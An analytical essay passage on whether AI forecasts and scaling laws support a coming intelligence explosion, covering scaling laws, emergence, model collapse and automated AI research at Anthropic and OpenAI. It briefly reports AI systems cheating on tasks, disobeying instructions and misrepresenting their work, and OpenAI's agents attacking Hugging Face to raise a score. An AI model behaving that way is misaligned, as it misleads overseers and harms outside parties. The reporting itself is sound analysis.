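FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list, though the proof has no formal recognition yet.

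A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. The experts may well have thought the chance would start lower and rise as AI improved, which would have made a proof in 2026 seem even less likely to them. A single such event doesn't show that they were wrong, because an event with a 6% chance should happen about one time in 17. But if the proof is correct, it fits the earlier pattern of AI reaching milestones sooner than experts expected, especially in mathematics.

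A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median 2030 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a very hard programming test, were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%. If AI turns out to do well on such a test, the median forecast will have been too low even though many panel members expected the result.

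### Whether the errors are growing

Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its authors later graded their predictions and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a later estimate put it at about 75%. People who expected rapid change therefore overestimated it, while FRI's more cautious panels underestimated it. If AI were moving faster than anyone could foresee, both groups should have guessed too low.

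Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything are much less stable. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. But when researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the answer was 2116. The wording changed the answer by almost 70 years, which suggests that many researchers had no firm view.

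In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The question required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected dates for general AI have at times moved later even while benchmark scores were beating expectations. The two can be consistent because, as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing human workers.

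None of this shows that forecast errors are growing. The 2025 forecasts were better than FRI's earlier ones, but that is to be expected because they looked only one year ahead instead of three. For a fair comparison, forecasters would have to answer similar questions equally far in advance, which is starting to happen. LEAP has begun repeating its questions, and the AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran their one-year survey again for 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes. If the new forecasts miss by much more than the old ones, with some too high and others too low, that would be the first real sign that people can no longer predict as far ahead as they could.

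## The argument from scaling, and whether larger models keep improving

Forecasters did well on the 2025 questions partly because AI scores had been following steady trends. The best-known argument that a singularity is coming extends those trends further. It has four premises:

1. Scaling keeps making language models more able.
2. Their growing abilities include AI research, so AI systems come to do most or all of that work.
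3. Automated research improves AI strongly enough to speed up further progress, which produces an intelligence explosion.
4. The resulting change is too fast for people to predict or adapt to.

The argument can fail at any of these points. If only the first premise is true, people get better and better software. If the second is also true, AI companies gain an enormous research staff, but progress could still slow as good ideas run out. Even if an explosion happened inside the laboratories, it would still be uncertain how fast life outside them would change.

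Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest early version of the argument in 2024. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he counted progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps. The compute behind the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithmic efficiency had been growing about as fast. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to achieve the same result.

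In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore a similar jump in ability, which would produce systems that could do an AI researcher's job. Millions of these systems might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

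Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of his case, and he called it highly imperfect. Nobody has a formula for converting effective compute into years of schooling, so five more orders of magnitude might produce a larger jump than the last one or a much smaller one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously for the later premises in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, saying that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus on an explosion driven by better software alone. If that can happen, the first premise has to hold only until AI systems can do AI research.

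### What scaling laws predict

The evidence for the first premise starts with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each one predicted text. For every token, which is a word or a piece of a word, they calculated −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average is the model's loss, or prediction error. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in seven has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

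The loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is the compute, used as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, if the model had enough data and training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

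Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less data or a smaller one on more. Kaplan's group advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and data should each increase by a factor of about 3.2.

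They tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms their advice. It also describes how other researchers traced the disagreement with Kaplan's group to technical choices, such as which parameters to count.

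Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by finite training data. The constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

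These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which imply a best ratio of about 20.

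The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts for Chinchilla and three larger models, with each increase in compute split equally between model size and data. The last column restates each loss as a number of equally likely tokens. At a loss of 1.974, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.2 of them.

| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Equally likely options |
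|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 7.20 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 6.83 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 6.59 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 6.44 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 2.7%. With Hoffmann's original constants, it would have lowered it by 3.5%, from 1.92 to 1.85. Each further increase takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by only about two-thirds as much. The loss can never fall below 1.817, which corresponds to about 6.15 options, so a model with Chinchilla's compute budget is already fairly close to the limit.

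Companies do not always follow the 20-token rule, because it minimises only the cost of training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they often train a small model on far more text than the rule specifies, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Why the error does not show which abilities will appear

A drop in loss as small as 2.7% can include a large improvement at something rare, because loss is averaged over all text. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the smaller one gave it 10%. The larger model has learned arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.0002.

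*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases where an ability seemed to arrive suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and similar problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. If such jumps are common, nobody can list the next model's abilities by studying the current one.

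Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a model must get five digits right and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden leap in the test score. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the group found smooth progress on addition problems when they gave partial credit, though other scientists thought the idea of emergence still held.

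The 2022 study already offered some support for both sides. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six of the tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large exam-style tests rises sharply once a model's loss drops below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including French–English translation, where the jump remains even with partial credit.

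The dispute matters less for the singularity than it might seem. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user cares about whole answers, and those can improve suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. The smooth curves offer some warning if researchers find the right skill to measure in advance, which they are still not very good at doing. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established laws for loss with the much less conclusive research on predicting particular abilities.

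### From longer training to longer thinking

The scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann cover only initial training on text, and developers have since found other uses for compute. Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 could reason usefully for only a few hundred tokens. At a human thinking speed of about 100 tokens a minute, that equals a few minutes of work, while millions of tokens would equal months. He guessed that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to detect their mistakes and make plans, so that they could use the extra tokens.

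OpenAI's o1, released later that year, worked along these lines. Reinforcement learning has since become a major use of compute. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of training, often built around artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to match and exceed initial training in the compute they need.

In some settings, using more compute to run a program can substitute for training. A 2021 study of the board game Hex, cited by Aschenbrenner, found that a program could make up for ten times less training compute by using about sixteen times more compute during play. If language models followed the same rule, running them ten thousand times longer on a problem would have about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in training. That is a big assumption, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

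Toby Ord objects that each step of this progress requires far more compute than the last. Under Kaplan's law, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, and halving it again multiplies the compute by another million. Reinforcement learning is inefficient in a different way, because a model may write ten thousand tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in ordinary training it gets a correction on every token. A company also has to pay for long thinking every time a customer asks a question, but pays for training only once.

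Ord describes the cost of reaching a new level for the first time. Reaching the same level later is much cheaper. One study of the price of getting a fixed score on a benchmark found that it falls five- to tenfold a year, and another found an average of thirteenfold. Genewein and colleagues, who cite both studies, use a more conservative figure for the underlying cost of compute, a fourfold fall each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and a step that is ten times too expensive would become affordable in about 20 months.

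Ord's argument implies that progress at the frontier depends on effective compute continuing to grow exponentially, not that progress will stop. That growth has so far produced steady progress, and a singularity needs more than that. Whether continued exponential growth would be enough depends on how much each extra unit of ability is worth, which the loss does not measure.

### The trends in ability

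METR's time horizons come closer to measuring useful work. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a little over three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In METR's later measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

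METR's January figures imply that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

The method has reached its limit for now, because METR has too few long tasks and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. A 50% success rate is too low for much real work, and a model's horizon at 80% is considerably shorter. The tasks also have clearer instructions and clearer criteria for success than most jobs.

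Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Doubling a task length of 16 hours five times gives 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. From March 2026, that would take until late 2027 if the length doubles every four months, and until early 2029 if it doubles every seven. The calculation assumes that a project of several months is just a longer version of a two-day task, which is doubtful if the long project also requires deciding what is worth doing.

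Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models that have taken it, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It has since risen fairly steadily, at about 15 points a year.

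Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 60-fold while the index rose by 24 points. Growth in the time horizon looks exponential and growth in the index looks linear, although both describe the same models. As with chess ratings, the shape of the curve depends on the scale, so neither graph can show that AI is heading for an explosion. Both show that models kept improving, and that improvement sped up around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

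In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI progress shows diminishing returns. Spending on AI research rose while yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models already scored about 90% on MMLU by 2024, so another 16-point gain was impossible. His stronger argument is that companies have achieved every gain by using more money and compute, and that no model has yet shown sustained self-improvement. This doesn't refute the first premise, but it gives no support to the third.

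### What scale achieved and what new methods added

Aschenbrenner describes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as basically just an increase in scale, with about 75 times as much compute. That was enough to turn a model that could sometimes write a coherent paragraph into one that could learn simple tasks from a few examples.

The Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another fairly clear case. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or the way they had trained it might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

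Most progress since then has had mixed causes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of this growth comes from more and better hardware, and the rest from better methods. They also cite a higher estimate for algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year, which would raise the contribution of methods to nearly 60%.

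These figures leave out most of what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model make better use of what it has already learned. He reports that GPT-4, after initial training alone, succeeded 5% of the time on a set of METR's agent tasks. The same underlying model succeeded 20% of the time with the further training it had on release, and nearly 40% with better training and tools.

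MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, shows how easily people can give scale too much credit. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. Its creators wrote that making models larger would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Aschenbrenner presents this as a failure of scepticism. But he also says that in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute, and that later training raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%. MATH's creators seem to have been largely right that progress would need new methods, though they were far too pessimistic about how long it would take.

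Scaling alone did not produce today's systems, but many of the new methods that helped produce them work only on large models and would have looked like failures on the models of 2019. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected, step-by-step reasoning began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions improved larger models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, though other researchers soon made it work on smaller models of a different design.

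### Text, chips, power and money

Training data is likely to run short first. A model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would need 44 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, contains more than 100 trillion, but Aschenbrenner notes that fairly simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, already used 15 trillion. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but the benefit shrinks quickly and is almost gone after about 16 repetitions.

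A 2024 study by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues cite, estimated that high-quality text would run out later this decade. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

AI systems can write new text to train on, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a model uses extra compute to search for better answers than it would normally give, and the next model trains on those answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way by playing against itself. Like reinforcement learning, the method needs a way to recognise a better answer, so it is likely to work less well in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues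 expect feedback to be slower and more expensive.

Compute has grown mainly because companies keep spending more, and their spending cannot keep growing at the present rate for long. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are already using more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If an industry spends 1% of a country's output and its spending grows 2.5-fold a year, it will need nearly all of that output after five years. Revenue from AI could pay for part of the increase, but revenue cannot exceed what customers can spend.

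Power supply limits scaling in a similar way. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each uses as much electricity as before, a one-gigawatt data centre has to grow to 16 gigawatts in three years, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips do more work with the same electricity, but designing them and building the factories to make them takes years.

Reaching these limits would slow scaling but not end it. If companies spent the same amount every year, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures. A tenfold increase would then take about 18 months, compared with about 12 now. But algorithmic progress might also slow if researchers need ever more compute to run their experiments.

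### Whether language models are the wrong design

Some critics think scaling will fail for a more basic reason. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In his view, a system with human-level intelligence would need to learn how the world works from sources such as video, and use that understanding to predict the consequences of its actions.

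LeCun said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. Within about a year, GPT-4 could answer questions like this. He has also argued that a language model's errors must accumulate as it writes, as they do in any long task where they go uncorrected. But reasoning models now often write thousands of tokens before giving a correct answer, because they can detect and correct errors along the way.

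LeCun's broader claim is still open. In September 2026, he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Some of the people building these systems partly agree. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI, because models cannot keep learning after training, have limited working memory and still struggle to make good decisions in interactive settings. They expect that researchers can add some of what is missing to existing models, whereas LeCun wants a different design. They also raise the possibility that models trained mainly on human writing inherit human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw experience.

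Gary Marcus's main complaint is that neural networks are unreliable. He argues that they learn patterns from examples and do not reliably apply general rules, so they make things up and fail in unfamiliar situations. For years he has recommended combining them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and progress since then has been very hard to reconcile with that title. Aschenbrenner complained that GPT-3 overcame the limits Marcus had predicted after GPT-2, and that GPT-4 overcame the next set.

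Marcus's prediction that larger models would remain unreliable has held up much better. In 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems at OpenAI that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Some of the most impressive recent results came from combining neural networks with rule-following programs, much as Marcus recommends. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI has used AI to produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Many of them are formalised in Lean, where a rule-following program checks each step. Marcus deserves some credit for that, though the neural network still had to find the proofs.

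A fundamental flaw in language models would not necessarily defeat the argument from scaling. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AI systems that fall short of human-level intelligence may still speed up the search for a better design. If LeCun is right that AI needs a new architecture, language models could help researchers find it, provided they are good enough at research.

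## Whether language models can do the research that improves them

The second premise of the argument from scaling is that AI systems will come to do most or all AI research. Some critics think this is impossible in principle. They argue that a language model learns to imitate human writing, so it can only recombine what people have already thought, and that a model that learns from its own output can only get worse.

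### Learning from its own output

The decline that the critics have in mind is called model collapse. A toy language made of separate words shows how it starts:

1. A model learns from human text in which a certain rare word makes up one word in a thousand.
2. The model writes a thousand words of new text. There is a 37% chance that the rare word is not among them.
3. A second model learns only from those thousand words. If the rare word is missing, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back.
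4. Some other words came up too often by luck. The second model takes those frequencies for the true ones, and its own output adds new accidents to the old.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the rate at which variety disappears when each model learns from words written by the previous one. Variety here is the chance that two words picked at random are different. If each model writes N words, this chance falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation, and eventually only one word is left. The chance halves about every 69 generations when N is 100, and about every 6,900 when N is 10,000.

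Real networks are less brittle, but researchers have found collapse in them too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues that demonstrated it. The paper also cites a study by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of generated text could stop larger training sets from improving the model.

This sounds fatal at a time when AI writing is filling the web, but the outcome depends on what developers do with their old data. Zenil and colleagues point out that models degrade when generated text replaces human text, whereas keeping the human text and adding to it can prevent the decline. Surprisingly little human text may be enough. Suppose it makes up 1/2 of the training mix in the first generation, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4 and so on. The share shrinks towards zero, yet after 99 generations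 only 1% of the original model's error remains. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error is never corrected. As with Ord's shrinking rounds, the difference is whether the series adds up to a finite total. (The calculation leaves out the accidents of sampling, which require larger samples as the human share falls.)

### Why imitation has no direction

Avoiding decline is not the same as improving. Let Q stand for the probabilities that the current model gives to every possible text, and R for those of its successor. If the successor trains only on the current model's output, its average loss is

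loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the current model's writing is, and the successor does not affect it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor's probabilities differ from the current model's, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best successor this training can produce is therefore an exact copy of the current model, and extra compute only brings the successor closer to that copy.

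The paper's title contrasts two kinds of prediction. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token with probability p takes up only −log₂ p bits. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974, for instance, is about 2.85 bits per token. Claude Shannon founded the theory of this kind of compression, which relies on how often things occur. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction instead weights every program that could have produced the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The digits of π, for example, look random to anyone counting frequencies, so statistical compression saves nothing, but a program a few lines long can print any number of them.

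Zenil and colleagues tested what kind of prediction language models make by having 26 versions of models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict streams of digits of the kind that a known set of 177,591 programs produces. They compared the models with a simple method that predicts each digit from the frequencies so far. A predictor that combines the predictions of many hypotheses, and gives this simple method a tenth of the weight, can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind. The median model was 36.5 bits behind, which means it gave the actual digits a probability about 100 billion times smaller than the simple method did.

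This is good evidence that ordinary language models don't predict in Solomonoff's way. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, since the largest model was half the size of Chinchilla and no developer trains models mainly to continue strings of digits. The paper's thesis is also narrower than its subtitle, which says that self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use that term for building explicit programs, equations or theories and testing them, and they accept that a neural network could do it. They also write that frontier systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra already include methods of this sort and are no longer purely statistical language models. The paper's conclusion therefore mostly doesn't apply to the systems at the centre of the singularity debate.

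### Answers that can be checked

Checking a model's answers steers it toward correct ones, which imitation alone does not do. Suppose a model solves a certain math problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of getting at least one right. A program then discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the correct ones it wrote. Its success rate rises, and it becomes able to solve harder problems.

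A strict form of the objection appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the outside world that the inputs lacked. But much research consists of working out what existing knowledge implies. A large number determines its factors, for example, but finding them can take an enormous amount of calculation. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, so recombining existing ideas can produce some very good science. Experiments also bring in new information from the outside world, whether a person or a model designed them.

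The method stalls when a model never finds a right answer, because there are no correct answers to keep. It also needs checks that are easy to run and hard to fool. The proof checker Lean provides these in mathematics, and in programming a computer can run the code and time it. Chan and colleagues expect conditions to be more favourable in AI research than in biology, since agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress.

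A test that is easy to run can still be a bad test. Code can pass all its tests and be impossible for anyone else to maintain, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to get a better score. Zenil and colleagues identify a harder problem, which is that a system improving without limit would have to improve its own tests. The rules of chess stay fixed while a program plays itself, but a scientist studying something unfamiliar has to decide what to measure. If one family of models does the work, sets the test and marks the answers, a rising score may show only that the models increasingly agree with one another.

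### What an improvement must do to compound

Good's loop requires a model to get better at improving itself, as well as at its job. Zhang and colleagues use a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. A model that trains on its own correct proofs and becomes better at mathematics has improved in the weak sense. In strong self-improvement, a model would invent a better way to train models, and its successor would use that method to invent an even better one. Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly done this.

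In the reviewed attempts at self-improvement, gains tend to level off. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models that revise their reasoning often make it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites the program around its own model, gets further but depends on benchmarks that people chose. In November 2025, El Louadi described the same pattern of modest gains over a cycle or two, followed by a plateau.

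Zhang and colleagues explain this with an idea from von Neumann. In the late 1940s he asked how a machine could build another machine at least as complicated as itself. He thought that below some critical size each generation would be simpler than the last, while above it the offspring could be more complicated than the parent. His design for a self-copying machine carries a description of itself, which it follows as instructions and copies for its offspring. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues propose that a system must cross an "introspection threshold" to keep improving without human help, meaning it must be able to simulate its own workings, evaluate them and change them. A theorem in the theory of computation guarantees that programs can simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, but the claim that lasting self-improvement requires this threshold ability is only a conjecture. They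 judge that today's language models fall short of the threshold, partly because a model has incomplete access to its own workings.

Even if the conjecture is right, it probably matters less for AI companies than it seems to, because it concerns a system that has to improve itself without outside help. An agent at Anthropic or OpenAI can read the training code, run it and test the resulting model without simulating its own network. Human researchers have improved language models for years without understanding the models or their own brains very well. For these companies, the practical question is how much of the research their agents can do, which differs a lot between writing code, running experiments and choosing what to study.

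### Writing the code

Most of the evidence about automated coding comes from companies measuring their own products. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

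Other figures from Anthropic suggest how much the eightfold increase in code overstates the speedup in its research. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

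There are good reasons to discount what staff say about their own speed. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

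Anthropic counts a coding session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found that an obscure debugging option was responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

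Another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, so this measure has the weakness that Zenil and colleagues describe. The number of human interruptions is harder for a lenient judge to distort. Anthropic reported that its own staff interrupted 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, though people may also interrupt less because they check less closely.

AI now writes most of the code and does much of the debugging. Engineers still direct the work and review the results, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

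### Running the experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, although they had much more compute.

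OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help with a day's work meets OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it is still some way from working alone. Both the announcement and the measurements behind it come from OpenAI.

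Results from controlled tests are more impressive. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up in this test does not imply the same for real training runs. The comparison with a skilled person is fairer because both start from the same code.

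A more open-ended test used a problem from AI safety research, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap researchers closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, the humans' result would correspond to a score of 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

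The agents devised and ran every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. That is a serious limitation for AI research in particular, because a quick test on a small model is useful only if the result holds on a large one.

An automated pipeline described in *Nature* in March 2026 came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote them up. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept and report that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so this shows that a machine can produce acceptable minor research from start to finish.

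### Choosing what is worth studying

In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%, up from less than 1% in February. This is the company's most quoted figure, and it seems to show that Claude is already in charge of a good part of its research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported it in September 2026 as "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

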